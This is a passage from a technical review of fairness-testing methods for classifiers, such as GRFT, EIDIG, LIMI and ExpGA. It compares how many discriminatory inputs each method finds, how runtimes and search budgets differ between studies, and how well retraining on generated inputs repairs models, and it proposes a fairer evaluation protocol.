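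Quan and colleagues tested GRFT on 261 models: five unrepaired networks, 64 repaired ones and 192 quantized ones, which store their numbers at lower precision so that they can run on small devices. On the unrepaired networks, GRFT found an average of 358,843 discriminatory inputs in 68.4 seconds, and EIDIG found 145,420 in about 11,457 seconds. These counts average over 16 combinations of dataset and protected attributes. (GRFT's average is 305,820 if each of the five datasets counts equally.)

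Quan and colleagues write that GRFT found the most discriminatory inputs in every case, but their own counts include two exceptions. On the census data with age and race protected together, all three gradient methods found slightly more than GRFT. On Bank Marketing, they found many more. EIDIG, for example, found 257,761 to GRFT's 138,389, even though GRFT's global phase had found 4,229 starting points and EIDIG's only 576. A large lead in the global phase therefore does not guarantee a larger total.

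It is unclear how much of the global phase's success comes from the genetic algorithm. If about 4% of a seed's altered copies are discriminatory, the first 100 copies will include at least one discriminatory input for 98% of seeds, and GRFT will move on before any crossover or mutation. On unrepaired networks, GRFT found an average of 3,848 starting points from 1,000 seeds, about as many as random changes would produce at that rate. The genetic steps probably matter more on networks where discriminatory inputs are rare.

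### What the gradient still adds

Quan and colleagues' phase-swapping experiment on the census data, in which NeuronFair's phases did no better than EIDIG's, also shows what gradients add to a random local search. Each starting point got 100 local steps:

| Global phase | Local phase | Discriminatory inputs found | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRFT (genetic) | GRFT (random) | 13,079 | 1.8 |
| GRFT (genetic) | EIDIG (gradient) | 23,039 | 706 |
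| EIDIG (gradient) | GRFT (random) | 2,340 | 22 |

The first two rows start from the same kind of global search, and the gradient-guided local phase finds 76% more discriminatory inputs than the random one. So gradients help choose which attributes to change, as ADF's early comparison with AEQUITAS also suggested. But the random local phase finds over 200 times as many per second. The experiment doesn't show whether the random phase would keep finding new inputs at that pace if it ran for the full 706 seconds.

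The first and third rows show that GRFT's global phase leads to more than five times as many discriminatory inputs as EIDIG's. However, one GRFT round tests 100 inputs while one EIDIG round tests a single pair, so GRFT tests far more inputs in the same number of rounds.

Computing gradients can't by itself explain a 400-fold difference in time, because backpropagation usually takes only a few times as long as evaluating the network. Quan and colleagues also point out that GRFT processes all seeds in batches. They say that batching is hard for methods that follow the gradients of individual pairs, but training a network routinely involves computing gradients for whole batches. A batched version of EIDIG's local phase might therefore keep much of its 76% advantage in a small fraction of the time.

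### Repaired models

Developers want to test a network again after they have tried to make it fairer, and discriminatory inputs are then harder to find. Quan and colleagues ran the methods on networks repaired in several ways. RULER, one of the repairs, retrains a network in two adversarial phases to balance accuracy and fairness. GRFT's own repair adds the fitness score to the training loss, which penalises the network for giving different probabilities to protected variants. The counts are averages over five datasets, with a zero where a method found nothing:

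| Repair | EIDIG | NeuronFair | ExpGA | LIMI | GRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on discriminatory inputs | 35,179 | 23,984 | 6,565 | 4,758 | 147,134 |
| CARE | 82,259 | 85,937 | 7,551 | 5,618 | 196,784 |
| RULER | 61,026 | 68,528 | 5,689 | 8,020 | 196,444 |
| Retrained with flipped copies | 840 | 2,011 | 620 | 1,425 | 7,217 |
| GRFT's own repair | 517 | 421 | 125 | 661 | 2,851 |

On the networks that still discriminate a lot, the gradient methods find many more discriminatory inputs than ExpGA and LIMI do. On networks retrained with flipped copies, LIMI finds 1,425 and EIDIG finds 840. Quan and colleagues suggest that fairer models have smoother gradients, which are less useful for guiding a search.

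NeuronFair doesn't fit this explanation well. It also follows gradients, but it found more on average than LIMI on the same networks. LIMI still found more on three of the five datasets.

How the methods allocate their effort could also explain LIMI's result. EIDIG searches locally only where its global phase has succeeded. After the flipping repair, its global phase found an average of 59 starting points, down from 434 on the unrepaired networks, so it made far fewer local attempts. LIMI's number of attempts doesn't depend on earlier successes, so if it kept its usual million latent vectors, it tested about as many inputs on the fair networks as on the unfair ones.

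Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, provide a partial check. They ran three gradient methods and GRFT on networks before and after repair. One of the repairs was ProF, their own method, which uses a constraint solver to adjust the last layer. The table gives the number of discriminatory inputs found after repair as a percentage of the number found before, averaged over 16 cases:

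| Repair | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair | GRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on flipped copies | 61% | 60% | 89% | 64% |
| CARE | 75% | 76% | 54% | 63% |
| GRFT's own repair | 63% | 58% | 37% | 50% |
| ProF | 6% | 12% | 5% | 16% |

If gradients are less useful on fairer networks, the gradient methods' counts should fall further than GRFT's. This happened consistently only with ProF, the most effective repair. But Ma and colleagues also sampled inputs at random and found that ProF had reduced the share that were discriminatory by about 90%. The gradient methods' counts fell by about the same proportion, so the smaller share could explain the drop even if the gradients were just as useful as before.

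Searches can also disagree widely about a single network, which the averages don't show. After the flipping repair on German Credit with age protected, NeuronFair found 2% as many discriminatory inputs as before, while ADF found 120% as many. A developer would have judged the repair a success using only NeuronFair and slightly harmful using only ADF. It's therefore safer to judge a repair with at least one search of each kind and a random sample.

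Compressing a repaired network can also partly undo the repair. Quan and colleagues quantized the networks they had retrained with flipped copies and searched them again with GRFT. On German Credit with age protected, the number of discriminatory inputs rose from 16,572 to more than 60,000 at all three levels of quantization. The effect was smaller on the census data, and the number fell on the law-school records with race protected.

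### Random forests and support vector machines

Black-box methods have a clearer advantage on models that provide no useful gradients. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Two inputs that differ only in protected attributes can still receive different probabilities, and when they do, ExpGA's fitness score works as it does on a neural network.

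The support vector machines in these experiments use a smooth function, so a tester who knew their parameters could compute gradients. The published white-box tools, however, are written for neural networks.

In one-hour runs, ExpGA found these numbers of discriminatory inputs:

| Dataset and protected attribute | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, sex | 141,049 | 156,259 | 145,226 |
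| Census, age | 29,467 | 46,035 | 78,064 |
| Census, race | 30,171 | 47,810 | 78,627 |
| Credit, sex | 65,009 | 4,247 | 47,570 |
| Credit, age | 34,048 | 3,673 | 9,377 |
| Bank, age | 27,099 | 8,885 | 29,574 |

AEQUITAS and SG also accept any kind of model, but they were much less dependable. SG found no discriminatory inputs in an hour for the support vector machine trained on the census data when the protected attribute was sex or race. AEQUITAS found 41 for the support vector machine trained on Bank Marketing, a success rate of 0.13%.

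LIMI works on both kinds of model too. On random forests, it found an average of 10,780 discriminatory inputs, 2.2 times as many as SG and 2.5 times as many as ExpGA. Its lead over SG was tiny on MEPS (3,958 to 3,865) and small on Bank Marketing. LIMI was far slower than on neural networks, finding one to four discriminatory inputs per second, probably because a forest of 100 trees takes longer to process each query. ExpGA did much worse in these tests than in its own paper, finding only 286 discriminatory inputs on the Adult forest with race as the protected attribute. Xiao and colleagues blame its dependence on LIME's explanations, which can be poor for some models.

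GRFT needs only output probabilities, so it should also work on forests and support vector machines. But all 261 models in its main experiments were neural networks, so its lead over LIMI and ExpGA may not hold for other kinds of model.

### What has followed

Several newer methods are designed to remove ExpGA's explanation step or its dependence on seeds. AFT, the tree-based black-box method from 2024, was more efficient than ExpGA and found discriminatory inputs that were 1.16 times as diverse. *One Size Fits All* (Zhao, 2026) keeps the genetic algorithm but replaces LIME with a single chi-squared test, a standard measure of statistical association, that ranks the features once for the whole dataset. The resulting tool, ChiGA, avoids the queries that LIME needs for each record, and Zhao describes it as faster and more robust across types of model. If that holds up, ExpGA uses more queries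 than it needs to choose seeds.

Guo and colleagues, who published the black-box method Cobweb in 2025, argue that the local phase, which searches around seeds, covers too little of the input space and yields discriminatory inputs that are too similar. Cobweb therefore spreads its first population evenly over the space and directs the genetic search to particular regions. This extends Quan and colleagues' finding about starting points, because GRFT still begins near real records and spends most of its steps close to what it has already found.

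Du and Chen's CausalFT can be added to either kind of search. It builds a causal graph from the training data and picks out the non-protected attribute that the protected one influences most. On Adult, for example, age interacts strongly with marital status. The search then leaves both attributes out of its random changes and pairs inputs that differ in one or both. Across six methods, CausalFT improved the underlying method in 1,209 of 1,296 test cases and added at most about 270 seconds.

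However, Du and Chen relax the definition of a discriminatory input. If a decision changes only when age and marital status change together, CausalFT can count the input as discriminatory, but the standard check, which changes age alone, would not. Some of the improvement may therefore come from counting more kinds of input, and CausalFT's counts aren't directly comparable with those for ExpGA, LIMI and GRFT.

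## How can runtimes and search budgets be compared fairly?

Two teams ran five of the same search methods on networks trained on the same census data, with sex as the protected attribute, and got almost opposite rankings. Xiao and colleagues, who built LIMI, stopped every search after an hour. Quan and colleagues, who built GRFT, let each search finish a fixed number of steps. The table shows how many distinct discriminatory inputs each method found:

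| Method | Xiao and colleagues: one hour at most | Quan and colleagues: fixed number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| ADF (white-box) | 11,540 | 50,331 |
| EIDIG (white-box) | 12,503 | 57,130 |
| NeuronFair (white-box) | 12,791 | 22,366 |
| ExpGA (black-box) | 40,877 | 2,831 |
| LIMI (black-box) | 86,065 | 30,194 |

In the first experiment, LIMI found seven times as many discriminatory inputs as EIDIG, and ExpGA found three times as many. In the second, EIDIG found almost twice as many as LIMI and 20 times as many as ExpGA.

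### What the one-hour limit explains

Xiao and colleagues also report speeds, so dividing each count by its speed gives the running time. EIDIG found 3.47 discriminatory inputs per second until the one-hour limit cut it off. The two black-box methods stopped before the limit, ExpGA after about 1,050 seconds and LIMI after about 2,060. At the same speed, EIDIG would have needed about 4.6 hours to find 57,130 inputs.

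An earlier experiment fits this explanation. Zheng and colleagues ran EIDIG to completion on the same dataset and attribute, and it found 57,386 discriminatory inputs in about two and a half hours, at 156 seconds per thousand. At that rate, it would have found only about 23,000 in the first hour.

The one-hour limit probably also stopped EIDIG before it had used most of its starting points. EIDIG takes 1,000 local steps from each starting point, and Zheng and colleagues found that 1,000 neighbours included 142 discriminatory inputs on average. At that rate, 12,503 discriminatory inputs would come from about 88 starting points, but EIDIG's global phase usually finds several hundred starting points. Quan and colleagues later showed that EIDIG finds more discriminatory inputs when it spreads the same number of steps over more starting points, so it would probably have found more within the hour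 if its local searches had been shorter.

### What the limit doesn't explain

A shorter run can't explain ExpGA's low count in the second experiment. Quan and colleagues ran it about 20 times as long as Xiao and colleagues did, for an average of 22,035 seconds on unrepaired networks, but it found one-fourteenth as many discriminatory inputs. ExpGA's own paper reported 141,049 in an hour for this dataset and attribute. The three published counts differ by a factor of up to 50.

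The networks certainly differed. Xiao and colleagues trained theirs for 1,000 passes through the data and report 88.2% accuracy, while Quan and colleagues report 84.2%. The inputs probably differed too, since Xiao and colleagues describe 13 attributes but an example applicant in the GRFT paper has 12. Preprocessing can greatly affect the results. On COMPAS with race protected, EIDIG found 13,451 discriminatory inputs in Zheng and colleagues' tests, which used a 400-column version of the data, and 158 in Quan and colleagues' tests.

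It's harder to tell how much of ExpGA's drop comes from the network rather than ExpGA itself. Quan and colleagues attribute the drop to ExpGA's first phase, which they say supplies too few good seeds. ExpGA picks seeds with a threshold on LIME's explanations, and a threshold that suits one network may reject most records on another. Testing a random sample of inputs on each network would help, because it would show how common discriminatory inputs were. Xiao and colleagues took such samples, but Quan and colleagues measured only the number of discriminatory inputs found, the time and the accuracy.

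### One tool at several speeds

EIDIG's speed also varies between papers, and so does its advantage over ADF:

| Experiment | EIDIG: found per second | EIDIG's speed as a multiple of ADF's |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, census data, sex | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Zheng and colleagues, census data, sex | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Quan and colleagues, average over unrepaired networks | 12.7 | 3.7 |

The last row covers several datasets, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Speed varies even within that paper. For example, EIDIG's local phase found 32.6 discriminatory inputs per second on the census data when GRFT supplied the starting points.

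Hardware may explain some of the differences in the middle column. Xiao and colleagues used a server processor listed at 2.1 GHz, and Zheng and colleagues used a desktop processor running at 4.2 GHz. EIDIG ran almost twice as fast on the desktop processor, which is close to the ratio of the clock speeds. This would be expected if the code spends most of its time on a single processor core and little on the graphics card, but it could also be a coincidence.

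Hardware is a less likely explanation for the last column, since each team compared the two methods on its own equipment. EIDIG's main saving is that it computes gradients only once every five local steps. If gradients take up a share g of ADF's running time, removing four-fifths of them makes the search faster by a factor of

1/(1 − 0.8g)

A speedup factor of 1.1 implies that gradients took about 10% of ADF's time, and a factor of 3.7 implies about 90%. The 121% speedup that Zhang and colleagues reported when they introduced EIDIG implies about 70%. The rest of the time goes to discrimination checks, duplicate removal and other bookkeeping, whose speed depends on the implementation, so a reported speedup may depend as much on the surrounding code as on the search.

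Rewriting a tool can even change which method is faster. Two studies, one by Xiao and colleagues and one by Zheng and colleagues, ran published code for AEQUITAS and found it about a third as fast as EIDIG on average. Wang and colleagues rewrote AEQUITAS in a newer version of TensorFlow, a library for neural networks, and judging from their figures, it was about 17% faster than EIDIG. They also adjusted its search limits, so the new code may not be the only reason. However, rewriting is sometimes necessary to include a method in a comparison. Du and Chen left some methods out of their experiments because the published code would not run.

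### Time per thousand and time to finish

Quan and colleagues point out that they measure how long a method takes to finish its whole search, while most earlier papers give the time per thousand discriminatory inputs. Their total of 11,457 seconds for EIDIG therefore can't be compared directly with the 156 seconds per thousand that Zheng and colleagues report. EIDIG found 145,420 discriminatory inputs in that time, or a thousand every 79 seconds, which is about twice as fast as Zheng and colleagues' figure.

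Comparing methods by time to finish also penalises a successful global phase, because each starting point it finds adds 1,000 local steps. On networks that Quan and colleagues had retrained with flipped copies of the training records, EIDIG finished in 2,716 seconds, less than a quarter of its usual time, because it found few starting points. Each discriminatory input took about 40 times as long to find as on the original networks.

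How DICE compares with other methods depends heavily on whether the comparison measures the time a full search takes or the number of discriminatory inputs found in a fixed time. A page on the GRFT project's website, *efficiency of grft*, lists DICE's average time as 4.9 days for one protected attribute of the census data. In the 15-minute runs in DICE's own paper, with sex as the protected attribute, DICE found more than three times as many discriminatory inputs as NeuronFair. A tester who plans to stop after 15 minutes doesn't need to know how long the full search takes.

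Time per thousand discriminatory inputs has a different problem, because a search can speed up or slow down as it runs. Zheng and colleagues report that, on German Credit with age as the protected attribute, SG found 1,034 discriminatory inputs in 500 seconds but needed 2,834 seconds per thousand. Both figures could be right if the second is an average over a longer run in which SG slowed down. NeuronFair found 3.7 times as many as SG in the 500 seconds, but was 27 times as fast when measured by time per thousand.

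A search can also run out of discriminatory inputs to find. In Quan and colleagues' experiments on COMPAS, EIDIG averaged 82 starting points. At 1,000 steps each, it made about 82,000 local attempts but found only 257 distinct discriminatory inputs. It may have found nearly everything within reach early and then kept returning to the same inputs, or its steps may have rarely succeeded throughout. The final total is consistent with both explanations, so distinguishing them would take a curve of the number found over time.

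### Setup time

Xiao and colleagues took 13 minutes on average to train LIMI's generator. They define speed by the time spent generating test inputs, which apparently excludes this training. On the census data, with sex as the protected attribute, LIMI found 41.7 discriminatory inputs per second and ExpGA found 39.1. Adding 13 minutes to LIMI's running time lowers its speed to about 30 per second, which is slower than ExpGA.

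But a tester can reuse the generator for every network that handles the same kind of data. If the tester spreads the 13 minutes over six networks, LIMI is again slightly faster than ExpGA. A company that retests its model after each repair should therefore divide the setup time among its tests, while an auditor who tests one model once should count all of it.

Papers don't always measure runtime in the same way for every method they compare. Zheng and colleagues count the time SG spends building explanations and solving constraints. This is reasonable, since SG needs both throughout its search, but it makes SG's times hard to compare with speeds that leave out LIMI's preparation.

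### Equal numbers of steps can mean unequal work

Quan and colleagues gave GRFT and the gradient methods the same nominal budget of 1,000 seeds, ten global rounds per seed, and 1,000 local steps from each starting point. But each GRFT round tests 100 inputs, so GRFT can test about 1,000 candidates per seed over ten rounds, while EIDIG tests about ten. EIDIG also sends at most one starting point per seed to the local search, while GRFT sends every discriminatory input from the successful round.

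GRFT began its local phase with an average of 3,848 starting points and EIDIG with 434. With 1,000 steps from each, GRFT made about 3.85 million local attempts and EIDIG made about 434,000. GRFT found 305,820 discriminatory inputs, equal to about 8% of its local attempts, while EIDIG found 150,672, equal to about 35%.

Quan and colleagues don't report these percentages. They come from dividing the totals in their tables by the number of local steps that their settings imply, and the same calculation works for each dataset:

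| Dataset | GRFT: starting points | GRFT: found per 1,000 local steps | EIDIG: starting points | EIDIG: found per 1,000 local steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 5,072 | 94 | 526 | 369 |
| Bank Marketing | 4,229 | 33 | 576 | 448 |
| German Credit | 5,107 | 72 | 422 | 411 |
| COMPAS | 269 | 1.4 | 82 | 3.1 |
| Law school | 4,565 | 120 | 562 | 227 |

EIDIG finds more discriminatory inputs per local step on all five datasets. The totals include the starting points, but there are too few of these to change the comparison much.

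GRFT's random steps only partly explain its lower yield. Many of its starting points are altered copies of the same record, so its local searches overlap, and a discriminatory input counts only once however often GRFT finds it. This overlap also lowers the yield of EIDIG's local phase. When Quan and colleagues ran that phase after GRFT's global phase on the census data, with 100 steps per starting point, it found 23,039 discriminatory inputs. If there were again about 5,000 starting points, that is 45 per 1,000 steps, compared with 369 from EIDIG's own starting points. Gradient-guided steps from GRFT's starting points still found 76% more than random ones, but that is much less than the fourfold gap in the averages.

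The same calculation helps answer the previous section's question of whether gradients become less useful as networks become fairer. It works for four of the five datasets on the networks retrained with flipped copies. (For Bank Marketing, the printed number of starting points equals the printed total for both phases, which is probably an error.) After retraining, the local phase added fewer discriminatory inputs per 1,000 steps, falling from about 310 to 17 for EIDIG and from about 92 to 4 for GRFT. Both rates fell by a factor of roughly 20, so in the local phase EIDIG's gradients seem to have lost no more of their effectiveness than GRFT's random steps did. EIDIG's total fell further mainly because its global phase supplied far fewer starting points.

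### GRFT was still much faster by the clock

GRFT finished in 68 seconds on average, although it made almost nine times as many local attempts as EIDIG. It made about 56,000 local attempts per second, while EIDIG made 38, taking about 26 milliseconds for each. A modern processor can evaluate a network with a few thousand weights in microseconds, so nearly all of those 26 milliseconds must be overhead, such as the fixed time added by each call to the network.

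Processing all seeds in batches probably explains more of this speed than avoiding gradients does. MAFT allows a cleaner test of batching, because its one-at-a-time and batched versions need the same queries and produce the same estimate. Wang and colleagues timed both on MEPS, which has 137 features. The one-at-a-time version was impractically slow, while the batched version computed 1,000 gradients in less than ten seconds.

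GRFT is the faster tool for a developer who wants to download one and run it today. That is weak evidence that a search without gradients is inherently faster, because GRFT uses batches and nobody has timed it against a version of EIDIG that also uses them.

### Better seeds can remove most of a lead

Methods also choose their seeds differently, and seeds can matter more than the search that follows. *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (2022) introduced I&D, a way of choosing seeds. On the census data, with sex as the protected attribute, 0.7% of randomly chosen seeds were already discriminatory inputs, compared with 4.9% of seeds chosen by clustering and 35.5% of seeds chosen by I&D. I&D took less than three seconds to choose its seeds.

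Four existing methods then ran with and without the new seeds. These are the average numbers of discriminatory inputs they found across seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute:

| Method | Usual seeds | I&D seeds |
|---|---|---|
| AEQUITAS | 123 | 3,225 |
| SG | 371 | 415 |
| ADF | 3,621 | 4,228 |
| EIDIG | 3,097 | 4,285 |

With the usual seeds, ADF found 29 times as many discriminatory inputs as AEQUITAS, but with I&D seeds it found only 1.3 times as many. Changing the seeds also reversed the ranking of ADF and EIDIG. So most of ADF's apparent advantage over AEQUITAS in this experiment came from how the two methods found their first discriminatory inputs.

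Giving every method the same seeds can hide the advantage of a good global phase, which finds starting points that a poor one would miss. It would be better to run each method twice, once with shared seeds and once with its own.

### What repeated runs can show

Repeated runs matter because these searches make random choices, and a single run may be lucky. Quan and colleagues averaged ten runs in their main experiments and report p-values below 0.02 for most settings. Xiao and colleagues averaged five, and Wang and colleagues averaged three for their main comparison.

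Repeating a search on one network shows how much the results vary by chance, but not what would happen on another network trained on the same data. The 16 cases that Quan and colleagues report for unrepaired models come from five networks, one per dataset, tested for different protected attributes. A method that happens to suit the census network can therefore gain an advantage in six cases at once. Ten more runs on that network would make the p-value smaller without making the result any more likely to hold on other networks.

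The contradiction between the two census experiments is of this kind. Both teams averaged several runs, so random variation within either experiment is unlikely to explain a fourteenfold difference for ExpGA. Training several networks on each dataset, from different random starting weights, would be a better use of computing time than adding runs.

### A fairer protocol

The same problem arises when comparing other software-testing tools. *RESTberus* (2026), a benchmark for tools that automatically test web services, gives each tool 10,000 requests instead of a time limit because the tools generate requests at different speeds. In a preliminary analysis, code coverage came within 5% of its final level after about 5,500 requests, and the number of distinct failures did so after about 6,000, so a larger budget would probably have changed little. Each tool ran ten times on each service with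 different random seeds, and the benchmark automatically restarted runs that stalled.

The number of discriminatory inputs found often keeps growing for as long as a search runs, so any single budget would be somewhat arbitrary. A fair comparison could work like this:

1. Train several networks on each dataset with the same preprocessing, and repair some of them. Publish the weights, and use random sampling to estimate what share of each network's inputs is discriminatory.
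2. Run every method with shared seeds and again with the seeds it would normally choose. Include random sampling as one of the methods.
3. Use the same code for every discrimination check and for removing duplicates, and have that code count the queries.
4. Let every method send inputs in batches of the same size, including the methods that use gradients.
5. Start the clock before any setup, such as training a generator or building explanations. Report setup time separately as well, for testers who can reuse the results.
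6. Count backward passes separately from queries, since a paid service will not provide them.
7. Record the time and the number of queries at each discovery, then plot the number found against both.
8. Repeat each search with different random seeds, and show how much the results vary between runs and between networks.

Some published comparisons already do part of this. Zheng and colleagues tested the local phase by giving every method the same starting points. On the census data with sex protected, EIDIG found 29 times as many discriminatory inputs as AEQUITAS in the full search, but only 2.5 times as many in this test. Du and Chen measure how long each method takes to generate a required number of distinct inputs, so a method can't gain simply by generating more.

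### The best method depends on what is scarce

The yields from Quan and colleagues' experiment give a rough idea of how the ranking could change. Suppose that the protected attribute has two values, so each discrimination check takes two queries, and that one gradient costs as much as three queries. Suppose also that MAFT, which estimates its gradients from extra queries, finds as many discriminatory inputs per local step as EIDIG. Leaving out the global phase, the comparison looks like this:

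| What is scarce | GRFT | Gradient method | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, using the published code | 4,471 found per second | EIDIG: 13 per second | GRFT |
| Computation on a local machine | 40 found per 1,000 queries | EIDIG: 108 per 1,000 queries or equivalent | EIDIG |
| Queries to a paid service, 12 features | 40 found per 1,000 queries | MAFT: 48 per 1,000 queries | MAFT |
| Queries to a paid service, 137 features | 40 found per 1,000 queries | MAFT: 6 per 1,000 queries | GRFT |

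MAFT needs more queries per gradient as the number of features grows, while GRFT's local steps use the same number of queries regardless of feature count. On these assumptions, MAFT finds more discriminatory inputs per query with up to 15 features, and GRFT finds more with 16 or above. The exact crossover isn't reliable because yields vary so much between datasets, but two careful teams could easily reach opposite conclusions by testing datasets on either side of it.

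A fair comparison also depends on how many discriminatory inputs a developer needs. When Xiao and colleagues retrained networks, they added generated inputs equal to 30% of the original dataset, or about 14,700 for the census data. EIDIG would take 19 to 70 minutes to find that many at its three reported speeds, while GRFT would take a few seconds at its average speed. Either would be fast enough for a developer who retrains a model once a month.

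## Does finding more discriminatory inputs make a better test?

Finding more discriminatory inputs doesn't guarantee a better test. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, retraining a network on about 200 inputs from AEQUITAS cut the share of random inputs that were discriminatory from 2.88% to 0.45%. Retraining on about 12,000 inputs from NeuronFair instead cut it to 0.19%, so sixty times as many inputs removed only a little more discrimination. The quality of a test also depends on how varied the inputs are and whether they could describe real people, which a raw count doesn't measure.

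### What a raw count leaves out

Every distinct discriminatory input adds one to the count, so the man in ADF's census example counts twice if he works 40 hours a week in one input and 41 in another. When Zheng and colleagues applied NeuronFair to face images, they dropped the local phase because the images it produced would differ by only a few pixels and do little to improve the network.

Some of the inputs describe impossible people. Zheng and colleagues note that a search might produce a 150-year-old and then have to move the age back into the permitted range. Range limits apply to one attribute at a time, so they still allow an 18-year-old with a doctorate and three decades of work experience. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a loan approved for a 10-year-old.

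The discrimination check can itself create an impossible person. The Adult dataset has a relationship column with values such as "husband" and "wife", so changing only the sex of a real husband produces a female husband. Xiao and colleagues checked for such correlations and concluded that the protected attributes were not significantly correlated with the others. But their figure for Adult, 0.09, is an average over attributes, which can hide one very strong correlation.

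### Measuring variety

Zheng and colleagues compare the variety of two sets of discriminatory inputs by asking how well each covers the other. For a method N and an older method B, the diversity of N relative to B is

(share of B's inputs that are close to one of N's) / (share of N's inputs that are close to one of B's)

"Close" means within a chosen cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. A result above 1 means N covers B better than B covers N.

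In the loan model, suppose one search finds discriminatory applicants at a = 7, b = 6; a = 7, b = 7; and a = 8, b = 8. Another search finds applicants at a = 3, b = 0; a = 5, b = 3; and a = 8, b = 8. If we ignore s and set the distance limit at 0.01, the second search covers all three of the first search's applicants, because a = 8, b = 8 is within that limit of each of them. The first search covers only one of the second's. The second search is therefore three times as diverse, although both found three inputs.

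Cosine distance depends only on the proportions between attributes, so the distance between (a = 7, b = 7) and (a = 8, b = 8) is zero. That makes it a questionable way to compare people whose attributes are integer codes.

By this measure, with the limit below 0.02, NeuronFair's inputs were on average 6.24 times as diverse as AEQUITAS's and 1.38 times as diverse as ADF's. Each method started from the same ten discriminatory inputs and generated 100 more around each, so the result applies only to the local phase and doesn't show which method reaches more parts of the input space.

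### Naturalness comes from the generator

Naturalness is how closely generated inputs follow the distribution of real data. Xiao and colleagues calculate it as

½ × (average column similarity + average pair similarity)

Column similarity compares the values of one attribute in the generated and real data. If 70% of real records and 50% of generated ones are men, the similarity for sex is 80%. Pair similarity compares how two attributes vary together, so it can detect that too many generated husbands are women. The overall score runs from 0 to 1.

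They took as many discriminatory inputs from each method as the original dataset had records, and averaged the scores over seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute:

| Method | Access | How it makes inputs | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMI | black-box | generative network trained on real data | 81% |
| NeuronFair | white-box | gradient steps from real records | 69% |
| ADF | white-box | gradient steps from real records | 69% |
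| EIDIG | white-box | gradient steps from real records | 69% |
| AEQUITAS | black-box | random inputs, then small steps | 58% |
| ExpGA | black-box | crossover and mutation of real records | 55% |
| SG | black-box | constraint solver | 49% |

White-box access can't explain this ranking, because black-box methods hold both first place and the last three. Xiao and colleagues attribute LIMI's result to its generative network, which restricts the search to records that resemble the training data. This is the most likely explanation, but a more direct test would be to score the generator's records before LIMI moves them towards the decision boundary. The other differences probably reflect how far each method moves from real records. MAFT takes nearly the same steps as EIDIG without access to gradients, so it should also score about 69%.

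The score describes a whole set of inputs, so a score of 81% doesn't mean that 81% of the people in it are plausible. Even a perfect test shouldn't score 100%, because discriminatory inputs lie near the decision boundary and most real applicants don't. If a network discriminates mainly against unmarried people, a representative sample of the people it discriminates against will contain a higher share of unmarried people than the dataset does.

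### Retraining on 200 inputs or 12,000

Zheng and colleagues tested whether larger counts help developers repair a network. They retrained each network on a random 10% of the discriminatory inputs that each method had found. They then sampled random inputs and measured the share that were discriminatory, averaging over five repetitions. The table shows the results for Adult with sex protected, where the share was 2.88% before retraining, and the average fall over all eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute:

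| Source of inputs | Inputs used (Adult, sex) | Share afterwards (Adult, sex) | Average fall, as published | Average fall, weighting cases equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEQUITAS | 200 | 0.45% | 81.18% | 72% |
| ADF | 3,337 | 0.26% | 83.30% | 77% |
| EIDIG | 5,739 | 0.21% | 84.49% | 79% |
| NeuronFair | 12,237 | 0.19% | 87.24% | 84% |

The published averages match the fall in the sum of the eight shares. German Credit with age protected began at 30.9%, which is 44% of the starting sum. When each case has equal weight, as in the last column, NeuronFair's lead over AEQUITAS doubles from 6 percentage points to 12.

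The first few hundred inputs seem to account for most of the reduction in discrimination. On Adult with sex protected, AEQUITAS's 200 inputs reduced discrimination by 84%, and NeuronFair's 12,237 reduced it by 93%. With race protected, about 1,300 inputs from AEQUITAS worked slightly better than 5,800 from ADF or 8,900 from EIDIG. But too few inputs can limit the reduction. On COMPAS, AEQUITAS supplied only about 66 inputs, and the share of discriminatory inputs fell by 27%, compared with 74% with about 1,100 from NeuronFair.

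These comparisons change both the method and the number of inputs. Using 200, 2,000 and 12,000 inputs from the same method would show the effect of the number alone. The comparisons also lack a network retrained without discriminatory inputs. Retraining with 200 inputs, less than 1% of Adult's training data, removed a surprising amount of discrimination, and some of that reduction may come from the retraining itself.

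### Equal numbers have unequal effects

Xiao and colleagues gave every method the same number of inputs for retraining, equal to 30% of the original dataset. They also measured the share of random inputs that were discriminatory:

| Dataset and protected attribute | Before | SG | ExpGA | ADF | NeuronFair | LIMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 7.13% | 6.33% | 6.94% | 6.45% | 6.15% | 2.51% |
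| Bank, age | 25.79% | 25.83% | 24.38% | 24.57% | 24.15% | 13.15% |
| MEPS, sex | 7.78% | 8.44% | 7.02% | 6.86% | 6.70% | 3.32% |

LIMI's inputs roughly halved the discrimination or better, while the other methods' inputs barely changed it. Accuracy fell by less than 1% on average.

Xiao and colleagues attribute LIMI's advantage to naturalness. Variety could explain it just as well, because LIMI starts from random points throughout its generator's space instead of searching around a few hundred starting points. Among the other methods, naturalness predicts the results poorly. On Adult with race protected, SG's inputs scored 46% for naturalness and ADF's scored 67%, but retraining on SG's inputs worked slightly better.

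The two teams' results also conflict. Both teams retrained a network on roughly 15,000 to 17,000 inputs from NeuronFair, using the Adult dataset with race as the protected attribute. The share of discriminatory inputs fell by 94% in Zheng and colleagues' experiment and by 14% in Xiao and colleagues'. The retraining procedure evidently matters more than small differences in the number of inputs.

Labelling may be part of the reason, because a generated person has no true outcome and the developer has to choose a label before retraining. Some teams use the majority vote of several models. If those models learned from the same data, they may share the bias the developer wants to remove, and their votes on a person who could not exist mean little.

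### Real records are a useful first test

Random sampling also produces unnatural inputs, because most random combinations of attributes describe no real person. Xiao and colleagues therefore measured the share of real records that were discriminatory as well. On Adult, it was 16.3% for race and 26.9% for age, compared with 7.1% and 10.7% of random inputs. If the people this network is used on resemble those in the dataset, the random sample understates its rate of discrimination by more than half.

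These shares also suggest a simple baseline: run the discrimination check on every real record. In Adult, with race protected, this would find between about 5,300 and 8,000 discriminatory inputs, depending on whether the test records are included. In one-hour searches, AEQUITAS found 3,393, SG found 2,893 and ExpGA found 4,215. The baseline needs no search and starts from real people. It works less well for German Credit, where 15.5% of 600 records is only 93 people.

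### Choosing varied seeds

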